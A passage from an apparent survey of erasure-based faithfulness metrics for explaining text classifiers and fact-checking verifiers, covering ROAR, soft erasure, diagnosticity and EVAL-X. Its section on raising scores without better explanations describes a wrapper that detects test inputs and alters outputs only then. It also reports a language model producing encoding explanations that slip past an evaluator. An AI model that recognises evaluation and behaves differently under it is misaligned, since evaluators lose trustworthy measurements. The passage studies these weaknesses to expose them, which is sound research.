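This is less damning than it sounds, because random search is very different from a random ranking. Random search draws up to 1,000 sets of tokens, calculates the erasure score for each and reports the best. LIME uses almost all of its 1,000 runs to estimate the importance of each token, and its ranking is scored only afterwards. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that for any such score, a search procedure can look for the best explanation directly. Its own search for high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency performed as well as LIME or better.

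LIME did better on comprehensiveness, where it beat random search on FEVER under both kinds of training. Redundant evidence is a likely reason. If any one of four words is enough to support a claim, a random tenth of the text will contain at least one of them about 34% of the time, so random search quickly finds a set with good sufficiency. To get good comprehensiveness, it must erase all four, which a random tenth does only once in 10,000 draws, so a ranking that identifies the four words has a large advantage.

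The search methods also had more computing time. They could use 1,000 runs for each of the four percentages of tokens, while LIME used 1,000 in total. When Hase and colleagues limited the search methods to 250 runs per percentage, LIME had the best comprehensiveness on FEVER. With ordinary training, it scored 33.86, compared with 29.13 for random search and 25.81 for parallel local search. The search methods still scored better on sufficiency.

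With enough runs, a search can come very close to the best possible score. On 500 very short SST-2 snippets, where the researchers could check every possible set of tokens, parallel local search matched the best sufficiency and came within 0.01 points of the best comprehensiveness. On FEVER, the search's scores were still improving after 1,000 runs.

The set with the best score isn't necessarily what the model used. Hase and colleagues discuss an example from De Cao and colleagues in which a model decides whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. A single 8 is enough to preserve the answer "more 8s", so a search for a small sufficient set may return just that digit, even though the model counted all the 8s and 1s. Hase and colleagues answer that the score is at fault, not the search. That is fair, but it means a better search can't fix the problem.

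### Claims from a new domain or a later period

"Out-of-distribution" can also describe intact text that comes from a different source or period than the training data. For a verifier trained on Wikipedia claims from 2018, this year's political speeches are out-of-distribution in this sense. Counterfactual training doesn't help with this, because it uses damaged copies of the same training examples.

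Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, trained BERT on one set of reviews and tested it on others. They expected explanations to become less faithful on unfamiliar reviews, but the erasure scores often improved. The table shows results for a model trained on Yelp business reviews and tested on Yelp reviews and two sets of film reviews. DeepLift, an attribution method, compares the network's activity on the real text with its activity on a blank one. Both comprehensiveness columns are normalised.

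| Test reviews | Model's F1 | DeepLift comprehensiveness | Random ranking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 96.9 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| SST | 86.8 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| IMDB | 88.6 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

DeepLift and the random ranking both score better on film reviews, where the model itself is worse. Their scores improve by the same amount, so DeepLift gains nothing relative to random. Both may improve because a less confident model has a smaller null difference, which raises every normalised score.

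An attribution method's score can also stay steady while its lead over a random ranking shrinks. For a model trained on IMDB reviews, the comprehensiveness of scaled attention, which multiplies attention weights by their gradients, was 0.48 on IMDB and 0.46 on SST. The random ranking's score rose from 0.16 to 0.27, so the lead fell from 0.32 to 0.19. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend trusting an attribution method on unfamiliar data only if it beats a random ranking there, and they treat a larger lead as a sign of greater faithfulness.

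Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues applied that advice to texts from later periods in *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations* (2022). One of their datasets, FactCheck, contains stories that a model must classify as truthful or as misinformation. They trained BERT on stories published up to May 2019 and divided each method's score by that of a random ranking, so a result of 1 means no better than chance.

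| Test stories | Model's F1 | Scaled attention's comprehensiveness relative to random |
|---|---|---|
| Same period as training | 71.1 | 2.85 |
| May 2019 to May 2020 | 70.6 | 0.99 |
| May 2020 to July 2021 | 73.5 | 1.06 |

The model classified newer stories about as well as older ones, but its highlights were no longer better than random. Someone who monitored only accuracy would have missed the change. This didn't happen on X-FACT, a dataset of short factual statements, where the same method stayed at between 1.58 and 1.74 times the random score. A fact-checking service that relies on erasure scores should therefore recalculate them on recent claims and compare them with the scores of a random ranking.

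## Which repairs make the test fairer?

Random rankings are also useful for judging the tests themselves. If they often score better than a real explanation, something is wrong with the test, the explanation or both. Researchers use this idea to check whether their repairs to erasure tests help.

### Diagnosticity

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, noticed that different tests can contradict each other. When they compared four explanations of one model's rating of a film-review snippet, LIME's explanation came last on sufficiency but first on a test that counts how many tokens must be removed before the predicted label changes.

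To find out which tests to trust, they introduced *diagnosticity*. This is the probability that a test gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations. For a test F and two explanations u and v of the same output:

diagnosticity of F = P(F scores u better than v | u is more faithful than v)

Nobody knows for certain which of two explanations is more faithful, so Chan and colleagues paired each explanation from an attribution method with a set of random scores and assumed that the random scores were very likely less faithful. They proved that if this assumption fails with probability ε, the measured diagnosticity is off by at most ε. If the measured value were 75% and ε were 5%, the true value would be between 70% and 80%.

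They built 8,000 pairs for each combination of model and dataset. The models were BERT and a CNN, an older type of network, and the datasets were two sets of film reviews and one of news articles. The explanations came from LIME, from deleting one word at a time, and from two gradient methods. The table gives averages over the three datasets.

| Test | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, CNN | Model runs per explanation |
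|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Does confidence rise as more important tokens return? | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Do more important tokens cause larger drops? | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| How many tokens must go before the label changes? | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Does deleting the top token change the label? | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Comprehensiveness ranked first and sufficiency second for both models, and both tests take little compute. The test that ranked last did so badly mainly because it counts ties as failures. Deleting a single token rarely changes the label, so the real explanation and the random one usually get the same score.

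This is good evidence that the two ERASER scores work better than the alternatives, but it has weaknesses. Beating random scores is easy, and a test that does so may still be unable to distinguish LIME from gradients. In addition, two of the methods work by removing words, which gives them an advantage on tests that remove words.

The method's most serious weakness is that it assumes what an erasure test is supposed to find out. In the 2020 ERASER results on FEVER, attention did no better than a random ranking. If attention was uninformative for that verifier, a test that correctly showed this would score lower on diagnosticity. The problem is worse for a verifier that ignores its evidence, because no ranking of the evidence tokens is more faithful than any other. Chan and colleagues did not include a fact-checking dataset.

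*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends diagnosticity to explanations that a language model writes in ordinary sentences. Suppose a model has learned that Rihanna is a singer and, for that reason, answers "No" when asked whether she is a researcher. An explanation that cites her album sales would be unfaithful. To judge which of two explanations is more faithful, the method uses edited models, which should give testers firmer grounds than a comparison with random scores does.

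### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues blamed unfamiliar inputs for misleading scores, and their remedy was to train new models on the damaged data. They called it ROAR, for "remove and retrain". Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted it from images to text:

1. Rank the tokens in every training and test example with the attribution method.
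2. Replace the top 10% with mask tokens.
3. Train a new model on the masked training data and measure its accuracy on the masked test data.
4. Repeat with 20%, 30% and so on up to 90%.
5. Do the same with randomly chosen tokens and compare.

If the attribution method found the important tokens, masking them should lower accuracy more than masking random ones. If it doesn't, the method may still have found them. Suppose a verifier uses "It opened to traffic in 1931" to check the claim about the Tarn Bridge, and the attribution method correctly highlights the year. After the tester masks the year, a new verifier can learn to use the sentence about the plaque instead. Accuracy then stays high, as it would if the highlight had been wrong.

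Madsen and colleagues' recursive version reduces this problem by recalculating the ranking after each round with the newly trained model. Once the first "1931" is gone, a faithful method should highlight the second one, and the next round removes it. They tested this version on the artificial dataset from Hooker and colleagues, in which four of 16 features carry the same information about the label. Recursive ROAR matched the correct removal order exactly, while ordinary ROAR did not.

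A single score summarises the results. It is the area between the accuracy curve for random masking and the curve for the attribution method, divided by the area there would be if accuracy fell immediately to its level with everything masked, which is treated as the maximum. A score of zero means the attribution method does no better than random masking.

The scores depended heavily on the model. On SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, integrated gradients scored −13.9% for an LSTM and 56.7% for RoBERTa. No attribution method was best on all eight datasets.

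SNLI is the closest of these tasks to fact-checking. Madsen and colleagues masked only one sentence of each SNLI pair, much as a tester might mask the evidence and keep the claim. On FEVER, masking all the evidence would leave the verifier of Atanasova and colleagues with just the claim, and its accuracy would be only about 14 points lower than with the evidence visible. Madsen and colleagues warn that their summary score becomes unstable when accuracy stays high after all the text being tested is masked.

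Retraining also lets a model infer the correct label from which words are masked. The researchers compute importance for the correct label, so the word "bad" may be masked in negative reviews but left in positive ones. A new model can then learn that any review still containing "bad" is positive. In one case, RoBERTa's accuracy rose slightly when more of the text was masked. Madsen and colleagues argue that this can make an attribution method look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful.

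For fact-checking, the main objection to ROAR is that it never tests the verifier that produced the verdict. Suppose a deployed verifier relies only on the words "did not" in the claim. A tester who masks FEVER's human rationales and trains new verifiers may well see accuracy fall, because the new verifiers relied on those sentences. This would show that the sentences are useful for the task, even though the deployed verifier never used them.

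ROAR also takes a lot of compute. With nine masking levels and the five random starts that Madsen and colleagues used, testing one attribution method requires training 45 models for each dataset and type of model.

### Soft erasure

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, keep the original model and change how the tester erases tokens. Ordinary erasure treats every token in the rationale alike. If two attribution methods both rank "1931" and "opened" as the top two tokens, they get the same score, even if one assigns "1931" far more importance than "opened" and the other assigns it slightly less.

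In soft erasure, every token loses part of its *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. Let xᵢ be the embedding of token i and aᵢ its importance, between 0 and 1. The new embedding is:

xᵢ′ = xᵢ ⊙ eᵢ, where each entry of eᵢ is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each number in xᵢ by the matching entry in eᵢ, so a zero entry deletes that number. Sufficiency uses q = aᵢ, so important tokens keep most of their numbers, while comprehensiveness uses q = 1 − aᵢ, so they lose most of them. If "1931" has an importance of 0.9 and "traffic" has 0.1, the comprehensiveness test deletes about 90% of the numbers for "1931" and 10% of those for "traffic".

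With x′ for the altered input, both soft scores then use the same formula:

soft score = max(0, m(x)ⱼ − m(x′)ⱼ) / null difference

For the null difference, the empty input here is a row of zeros for every token.

Zhao and Aletras compared the diagnosticity of the ordinary and soft scores, using five attribution methods based on attention or gradients. Random guessing would give a diagnosticity of 0.5.

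| Dataset | Ordinary comprehensiveness | Soft comprehensiveness | Ordinary sufficiency | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.409 | 0.431 | 0.384 | 0.467 |
| AG News | 0.416 | 0.649 | 0.385 | 0.294 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.315 | 0.628 | 0.344 | 0.560 |
| MultiRC | 0.434 | 0.406 | 0.282 | 0.527 |
| Average | 0.394 | 0.529 | 0.349 | 0.462 |

Soft erasure improved both averages, but only from well below chance to about chance level. The figures for the ordinary scores are also hard to reconcile with those in the earlier study. For BERT on SST, Chan and colleagues measured a diagnosticity of 75.4% for comprehensiveness, while Zhao and Aletras measured 40.9%.

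Part of the gap may come from the choice of attribution methods, since Zhao and Aletras did not use LIME or single-word deletion. They also count negative losses as zero, which can create ties. They suggest that attribution methods sometimes select the same uninformative words repeatedly, so a random selection can contain more information. If that is right, some of the "faithful" explanations in their pairs may have been no better than the random ones, and we could then learn little about the tests from diagnosticity.

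Another weakness of the formulas is that an attribution method can get a perfect result on both tests by giving every token an importance of 1. The sufficiency test then leaves the input untouched, so the loss is zero. The comprehensiveness test deletes everything, so the loss equals the null difference and the score is 1. This is the soft version of highlighting the whole document. A tester can prevent it by giving every method's scores the same average, but the formulas don't require this.

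One of Zhao and Aletras's examples could reflect this problem. For a news story about a softball team, integrated gradients gave all the tokens similar importance. The ordinary comprehensiveness of this explanation was 0.186, slightly worse than the 0.194 for a random one. Its soft comprehensiveness was 0.997, compared with 0.003 for the random one. Zhao and Aletras take this as a sign that soft erasure captures importance spread over the whole text. But if the similar scores were all high, the formulas would have produced a good result whether or not importance was really spread over the text.

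Soft erasure probably makes inputs less strange than deletion does, because many models are trained with *dropout*, which sets randomly chosen values inside the network to zero. Still, an embedding with 90% of its values set to zero doesn't correspond to any word in the model's training data. Zhao and Aletras did not test a fact-checking model. Such a test should leave the claim's embeddings intact, since the formulas otherwise alter every token in the input.

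### Training the verifier for the test

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* takes the opposite approach to ROAR by preparing the model for masked text in advance, so that a tester can score the same model that people will use.

During training, half the examples in each batch stay complete. For each of the others, the researchers draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of the tokens at random. This covers more cases than the counterfactual training by Hase and colleagues, where the damaged copies never kept more than half their tokens. The tester can then mask the top-ranked tokens in steps and recalculate the ranking each time, as in recursive ROAR, but without retraining.

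The researchers also check whether the masked inputs are familiar to the model. They record its internal activity on randomly masked examples, then test statistically whether its activity differs on inputs masked according to an explanation. Inputs passed this check consistently only when the model had trained with masks, apart from a few datasets at 100% masking. Passing doesn't prove that an input is familiar, because the check may have missed a difference.

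The table compares scores on SST-2 with those from recursive ROAR, using the same area measure. Both studies used RoBERTa.

| Attribution method | Recursive ROAR | Model trained with masks |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 26.1% | 40.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 32.9% | 45.3% |
| Masking one token at a time | Not tested | 171.3% |
| Search for the best masking order | Not tested | 187.3% |

Scores can exceed 100% because these last two methods distinguish tokens that support the prediction from those that count against it. Masking the supporting tokens first can push the model towards the wrong label, which lowers accuracy further than masking everything would. The search method is also bound to do well, since it looks for the order with the best score.

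The higher scores for gradients don't necessarily mean that the explanations improved, because training with masks changes the model, and the masks in recursive ROAR can give away labels. Testing an ordinary model wouldn't have isolated the effect, since masked inputs would have been unfamiliar to it and the scores unreliable.

The 16 datasets include SNLI, MNLI (a larger dataset of the same kind) and BoolQ, which pairs questions with passages, but none is a fact-checking dataset. Like counterfactual training, this training could encourage a fact-checking verifier to rely on the claim's wording, unless the developer relabels the examples that have lost their deciding evidence.

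The method also has to be part of the original training, so it can't help someone test a finished verifier. It depends on mask tokens, which most current language models lack. For models without them, the researchers suggest stating in the prompt that some words are redacted, but they leave testing this to future research.

### Erasing less at a time

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) combine extra training with smaller deletions. They further train a copy of the model on inputs with up to 10% of their elements removed at random. They then delete a random half of the rationale, capped at 10% of the whole input, and check whether the copy's prediction is still correct. They repeat this with 50 random selections and average the results. For the counterpart of sufficiency, they delete a random part of the text outside the rationale, with the same cap.

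On an average FEVER document of 327 tokens, the limit would be about 32 tokens. If the rationale were the six words "It opened to traffic in 1931", each test would delete three of them, and the year would disappear only half the time. The copy would therefore receive fairly normal text, but the test would be weaker. The version that deletes text outside the rationale would be weaker still, because if the highlight missed the deciding sentence, deleting a tenth of the document at random would often leave most of that sentence in place.

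To judge their method, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to an explanation from an established attribution method. A good test should rank the versions from least to most noisy. This check allows finer comparisons than diagnosticity, although it still assumes that the original explanation was good.

On images, the repair made a large difference. For one attribution method, ordinary erasure ranked the noisier explanations of a ResNet model as better, while F-Fidelity mostly put them in the correct order. On text, ordinary erasure was already almost perfect. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to how well each model copes with missing input:

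| Model and data | Complete input | 10% masked | 10% masked, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, images (CIFAR-100) | 73.2% | 41.8% | 73.0% |
| LSTM, film reviews (SST-2) | 82.5% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Transformer, film reviews (SST-2) | 80.9% | 73.3% | 78.9% |

They conclude that simpler tests are preferable when a model stays accurate with tokens missing, as many text models do. This is the best evidence that unfamiliar inputs may be a smaller problem for text than the objections suggest. But the text models were small, with at most four layers, and the tasks used film reviews and yes-or-no questions. A tester can repeat the check on any verifier by masking random evidence tokens and measuring accuracy. On FEVER, high accuracy could also mean that the verifier relies on the claim, so the tester should also measure accuracy on the claim alone.

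F-Fidelity also scores the copy instead of the original. In an experiment with ResNet, the copy agreed with the original less often as the researchers removed more tokens or pixels during the extra training.

### Putting different models on the same scale

The normalised AOPC of Edin and colleagues converts a score to its position between the worst and best scores that any ranking could get for that model and text. It leaves the model and the deletions unchanged.

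Edin and colleagues compared rankings before and after the correction, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. For rankings of attribution methods within one model, the correlation was at least 0.81 on all five datasets of longer texts. For rankings of models, it was as low as 0.43 for sufficiency and 0.25 for comprehensiveness.

Using BERT on a powerful graphics processor, the correction took about a minute for a 100-token text and about ten minutes for a 512-token text when the search kept five candidate rankings at each step. On a dataset of news articles, the search needed 1,000 candidates before its results settled.

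The correction doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs and may even be affected by it, because the search for the best and worst scores can find combinations of masked tokens that make the model behave strangely. Like dividing by the null difference, it also magnifies tiny differences when a verifier barely uses its evidence. The twelve models in the study included versions of GPT-2, so the method works on text-generating models. The study's closest task to fact-checking was SNLI.

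### Choosing a repair

These studies report no claim verification results for the repairs in the table below, and none tested a current large language model. Counterfactual training and the null difference do have results on FEVER, with the problems described in earlier sections.

For a verifier already in use, the safest choice is to keep the original model, erase whole sentences from the evidence, and compare the effect with that of erasing equally long irrelevant sentences. Normalised AOPC is worth the extra computation for comparing verifiers. Developers who are still training a verifier can do better by including masked evidence in the training data, with labels that reflect what is missing.

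| Repair | What the tester erases | Which model gets the score | Can it evaluate one verdict? | What can still distort the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR | Top-ranked tokens in the training and test data | New models | No | Redundant evidence; masks that give away the label |
| Recursive ROAR | The same, with a new ranking each round | New models | No | Masks that give away the label |
| Soft erasure | Part of every token's embedding | The original | Yes | The scale of the importance scores; unfamiliar embeddings |
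| Training with masks | Top-ranked tokens, with a new ranking each round | The verifier itself, if it trained with masks | Yes | Greater reliance on the claim |
| F-Fidelity | A random part of the rationale or of the other text | A copy with extra training | Only for the copy | Differences between the copy and the original |
| Normalised AOPC | Top-ranked tokens | The original | Yes | Unfamiliar inputs; a very narrow range of possible scores |

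## Can the scores be raised without better explanations?

A developer can raise erasure scores without finding a better explanation, either by changing how the verifier responds to shortened text or by picking whichever highlight scores best. Hsia and colleagues changed the verifier's response to shortened text while keeping the verdicts and highlights almost unchanged. On FEVER, this raised LIME's comprehensiveness from 0.09 to 0.91, and that of random highlights from 0.04 to the same 0.91. The title of their paper refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.

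### A wrapper that recognises the test

Erased text usually looks very different from ordinary text, so a program can learn to recognise an erasure test and change its output only then. Hsia and colleagues built such a program in these steps:

1. Run the verifier and an attribution method on every training example, and take the top 10% of tokens as the rationale.
2. Make two more versions of each example, one with only the rationale and one with the rationale deleted.
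3. Train a second model, the *case detector*, to recognise which version it has received. For the two shortened versions, it must also recover the verdict that the verifier gave on the full text.
4. Put both models inside a wrapper. If the detector reports a full text, the wrapper returns the verifier's own output.
5. If the detector reports a rationale on its own, the wrapper gives the recovered verdict a probability of 1.
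6. If the detector reports a text without its rationale, the wrapper gives that verdict a probability of 0.

The detector chooses among five cases when there are two possible verdicts and seven when there are three. Hsia and colleagues used BERT for both models and trained a new detector for each attribution method.

For example, suppose this were done with the verifier that returns "refuted" whenever a claim contains "did not". The verifier gives "refuted" a probability of 0.90, the highlight is the Lakers sentence, and the detector makes no mistakes.

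| Text supplied with the claim | Shortcut verifier | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| All the evidence | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Highlighted sentence deleted | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Highlighted sentence alone | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Comprehensiveness rises from 0 to 0.90, and sufficiency improves from 0 to −0.10. These are the best possible scores for a verifier that gives its verdict a probability of 0.90 on the full input, but it still decides every real case from two words in the claim.

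The wrapped system's output depends on whether the sentence is there, but only for texts that a tester has cut up. So although one could call the scores correct, they don't show how the system reached its verdict on the full text, which is what a reader of the highlight wants to know.

### How much a wrapper can gain

As in the Tarn Bridge example, combining the two scores cancels out c, the confidence on the full text. If p is the confidence on the rationale alone, q is the confidence on the rest, and higher sufficiency is better, as in Hsia and colleagues' version, the sum of the scores is:

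(c − q) + (p − c) = p − q

A wrapper with a perfect detector makes p equal to 1 and q equal to 0, so its two scores always total 1, the maximum. The value of c only determines how that total divides between them. A developer could shift the balance towards sufficiency by making the verifier less confident on full texts, but only until its confidence reaches one divided by the number of verdicts. On a two-verdict task, confidence below 0.5 would change the verdict.

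Confident verifiers therefore have much more room to improve on comprehensiveness than on sufficiency. On film reviews, BERT's average confidence was 85.8% with only the rationale, close to the ideal of 100%, but 77.7% with the rationale deleted, far from the ideal of 0%. The wrapper improved comprehensiveness by 0.59 on average and sufficiency by only 0.05.

### The results on FEVER

The table converts sufficiency to ERASER's sign convention, so lower is better. The combined score is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, with a maximum of 1. Some combined scores differ by 0.01 from the values calculated from the other columns, presumably because of rounding.

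| Highlights | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Combined | Verdict F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.09 | 0.23 | −0.14 | 90.7 |
| LIME, with wrapper | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.85 | 90.0 |
| Random | 0.04 | 0.24 | −0.21 | 90.7 |
| Random, with wrapper | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 90.0 |

Random highlights with the wrapper score far better than LIME without it, even though choosing them doesn't involve the verifier. The wrapper improved their sufficiency less than LIME's, probably because the detector has to recover the original verdict from a random tenth of the text.

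The F1 score fell by 0.7 points because the detector sometimes misclassified a full text as shortened, and the wrapper then overwrote a real verdict. This was rare, as the detectors correctly classified 99% of full texts, averaged over all datasets and attribution methods. On FEVER their overall accuracy was between 90.7% and 93.1%, so most of their mistakes must have been on shortened texts, where a mistake reduces the inflated score but doesn't affect users.

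Hsia and colleagues also report FEVER scores for attention and gradients, but these can't be trusted. In both the 2023 and 2024 versions of the paper, these scores match those for Evidence Inference, a dataset of medical trial reports, to two decimal places. The attention detector was 93.1% accurate on FEVER and 78.6% on Evidence Inference, so identical scores are very unlikely and probably come from a copying error. The LIME and random rows don't have this problem.

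The attack depends on recognising shortened text, and Hsia and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail when the erased versions look natural. A page missing one sentence is harder to recognise than a page missing a tenth of its words, which is another reason to erase sentences rather than tokens. However, a single sentence on its own would still be easy to recognise if the verifier normally receives a whole page.

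### EVAL-X, a separate model as judge

If the verifier's outputs on shortened text are unreliable, a tester could give the rationale to a different model. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proposed a score computed this way, called EVAL-X. It was meant to address the kind of code that Yu and colleagues had warned about, in which one network's selection reveals the answer to another network.

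Jethani and colleagues show an extreme case with images of handwritten digits. A selecting network picked a single pixel from each image, and the predicting network identified the digit from that pixel with 96.0% accuracy. One pixel can't show what a digit looks like, but its position can encode which digit to output. They prove that one selected feature is enough to encode the label whenever the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as labels. A 327-token document with two possible verdicts easily meets the second condition.

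EVAL-X trains an evaluator on inputs in which each feature has a 50% chance of being masked. The masking is random, so its pattern carries no information about the label and the evaluator has to learn from the remaining features. The tester then gives the evaluator only the rationale and measures its accuracy. For the single-pixel highlights, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, about what guessing among ten digits would give. ROAR can't detect such a code, because its retrained model can learn the code too.

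Hase and colleagues object that the evaluator, EVAL-X, isn't the model that made the prediction, so its score may not reflect faithfulness to that model. In fact-checking, EVAL-X would show whether the highlighted words help predict the correct verdict, so a verifier that ignored those words would get the same score as one that used them.

Hsia and colleagues also found ways to keep EVAL-X from detecting codes, and tested them on film reviews. Their simpler method counts how often each word appears in positive and negative reviews. Once the model has predicted a label, the method highlights the words in the review that are most typical of that label. It uses nothing else from the model.

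| Words highlighted | Evaluator's accuracy | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% | 92.5% |
| 5 | 77.6% | 92.5% |
| 10 | 83.7% | 92.5% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 92.5% |

Jethani and colleagues treat a sharp drop in accuracy as the sign of a code. Hsia and colleagues set the threshold at a 10% drop, so by their rule EVAL-X detects a code in the shortest highlights but not in those of ten words or more. A lower threshold would catch more of these, but accuracy hardly drops for 50-word highlights.

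Their other method queries the evaluator to find a word that makes it output the desired label. An attacker with direct access to the evaluator needs only one word to match the model's accuracy exactly. An attacker without access can use the public training recipe and data to train several imitations and combine their votes. Highlights made this way passed the threshold at 50 words or more.

### What counts as a code?

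The word-counting attack invites an objection. Words such as "terrible" really are evidence of a negative review, so perhaps EVAL-X was right to reward them. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, offer a definition that helps to settle this. An explanation encodes the label if knowing that the method chose these words says more about the label than the words do:

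P(label | these words, and the method chose them) ≠ P(label | these words)

Suppose a review calls the day terrible and the film great. If a method highlights "terrible" only when the model has predicted "negative", the choice of highlight reveals the prediction. The word is real evidence, but highlighting it adds information about the prediction that the word alone doesn't give.

Puli and colleagues prove that the explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. This doesn't contradict the attacks, because the proof assumes an ideal evaluator, a score based on the probability the evaluator gives to the label rather than on its accuracy, and no limit on the explanation's length. Highlights are normally short, and under a length limit an explanation that encodes can score higher than one that doesn't.

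Their example has three coin flips, a, b and c. The label has a 90% chance of matching a if c is 1, and a 90% chance of matching b if c is 0. An explanation that may show only one flip shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0. Overall, a matches the label 70% of the time, but it matches 90% of the time when the explanation shows it. EVAL-X scores this explanation higher than one that always shows c, even though the reader never learns that c decided which flip mattered. Something similar could happen in fact-checking if two bridges share a name. A highlight might give one bridge's opening date and omit the sentence that shows which bridge the claim is about.

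Puli and colleagues developed a score called STRIPE-X to detect such cases. It includes a measure of how much the choice of words reveals beyond the words themselves. They prove that it ranks every explanation without a code above every explanation with one. When they used it on a language model's explanations of film-review sentiment, they found codes even though they had prompted the model to avoid them, so codes can evidently arise without anyone trying to cheat.

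### Choosing the highlight by its score

A milder form of optimisation leaves the verifier unchanged and searches for the highlight with the best score. Zhou and Shah defend this in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*. They argue that if comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure the quality of an explanation, it makes more sense to search directly for one with a good score than to use LIME and hope for one.

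Their search works like the one Edin and colleagues use, building a ranking one word at a time and keeping the 100 best candidates at each step. On film-review snippets averaging 19 words, it reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740 and a sufficiency of 0.020, compared with 0.682 and 0.033 for LIME, in slightly less time. When it kept only one candidate at each step, the search still beat LIME and was more than ten times faster. Hase and colleagues' parallel local search also beat LIME on FEVER when it had enough runs.

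Zhou and Shah took the Goodhart objection seriously and tested it in several ways:

- **Other erasure scores.** The searched rankings needed to remove the fewest words to change the label, 25.2% of the text compared with 28.1% for LIME. They were also competitive on two other scores, but not on a fourth, which the researchers consider flawed because random rankings did best on it.
- **Noise.** If the search had exploited odd reactions to particular fragments, shuffling the ranking slightly should have ruined its scores. They fell a little faster than those of other methods on some measures but stayed the best overall.
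- **Known answers.** The researchers gave the reviews random labels and inserted words or sentences that revealed the label, so a model could do well only by using the insertions. The search found all the inserted single words, as LIME did. When only one label had inserted sentences, it ranked 92% of the inserted words at the top, compared with 84% for LIME. When both labels had them, LIME did better, at 72% to 67%.

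The comparison with known answers is the strongest of these tests, because the others also work by deleting words. Zhou and Shah point out that a search can't optimise for the known answers directly, since it has no access to them. They found at most slight overfitting, which is reassuring for short film reviews. They did not test FEVER documents, which are about 17 times as long and give a search far more fragments to exploit.

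Searching for a highlight is also less dangerous than wrapping the verifier, because the search can only use changes in output that the verifier already shows when evidence is erased, while the wrapper adds such changes. If the "did not" verifier gives the same output whatever happens to the evidence, no choice of evidence words will give it good comprehensiveness.

Scores for written explanations can also be raised without better explanations. One common measure, the counterfactual test, changes the input and checks whether the explanation mentions the changes that affected the prediction. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) proves that a model can get a perfect score by mentioning every change, even those that didn't affect the prediction. To catch such tricks when training on a faithfulness measure, *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026)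 tracks explanation length, in case the model learns to say less to avoid penalties, and the share of words copied from the prompt, in case it repeats everything to guarantee a match.

### When nobody is optimising

Hsia and colleagues conclude that these scores are unsuitable as benchmarks. They hold that serious efforts to improve a benchmark score should produce real progress, as efforts to reduce errors on ImageNet did for computer vision. The scores can still be informative about a model that nobody tuned for them. On film reviews without the wrapper, deleting the words LIME selected reduced BERT's confidence to 61.3%, while deleting random words left it at 94.8%. That model had no special training for the test, so the gap is good evidence that LIME found words the model needed.

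This defence holds only if the score had no influence on the verifier or on the choice of highlight. A developer can break that condition unintentionally, for example by training twenty versions of a verifier and releasing the one with the best comprehensiveness, which may be the one that reacts most oddly to gaps in the text. Someone who tries many attribution methods and reports the highest-scoring one runs a similar risk, unless they confirm the result on new claims and with a test they didn't use to choose the method.

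An outside auditor usually can't know what the developer optimised. Testing with intact text offers some protection, because the wrapper passes ordinary-looking text to the original verifier. For example, the auditor could replace the Lakers sentence with "He played for the Giants and no other team", as Schuster and colleagues did. The "did not" verifier would still return "refuted", with or without the wrapper.

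## Do erasure scores agree with other measures of faithfulness?

Another way to check an erasure score is to compare it with a different measure of faithfulness. The two often disagree. Flaws in the measures explain some of the disagreement, but a small mathematical example shows that measures can disagree even when every number is exact.

### Three measures with three winners

The example comes from Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. They call two measures *rank-non-equivalent* if the measures rank at least one pair of explanations in opposite orders. They prove that this holds for any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and *infidelity*, a score that Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019.

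Infidelity tests the numbers that an attribution method assigns. It treats a weight of 0.15 on a sentence as a prediction that deleting the sentence will lower the model's confidence by 0.15. The tester changes the input in various ways and averages the squared errors of these predictions:

infidelity = E[(φ · I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²]

Here φ is the list of weights, I is the change to the input x, and s is the model's confidence. The product φ · I is the predicted drop, s(x) − s(x − I) is the actual drop, and E is the average over all the changes. Lower infidelity is better, and zero means every prediction was right. Infidelity needs weights, so it can't score FEVER's human rationales or the sentences a verifier cites.

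The proof uses a model with four input features that scores 20 when all four are present. Dividing by 20 turns the scores into probabilities, so we can treat the features as four evidence sentences, A to D, and the score as a verifier's confidence in "supported". The claim is always in the input.

| Evidence shown | Score in the proof | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All four sentences | 20 | 1.00 |
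| B, C and D | 8 | 0.40 |
| A, C and D | 17 | 0.85 |
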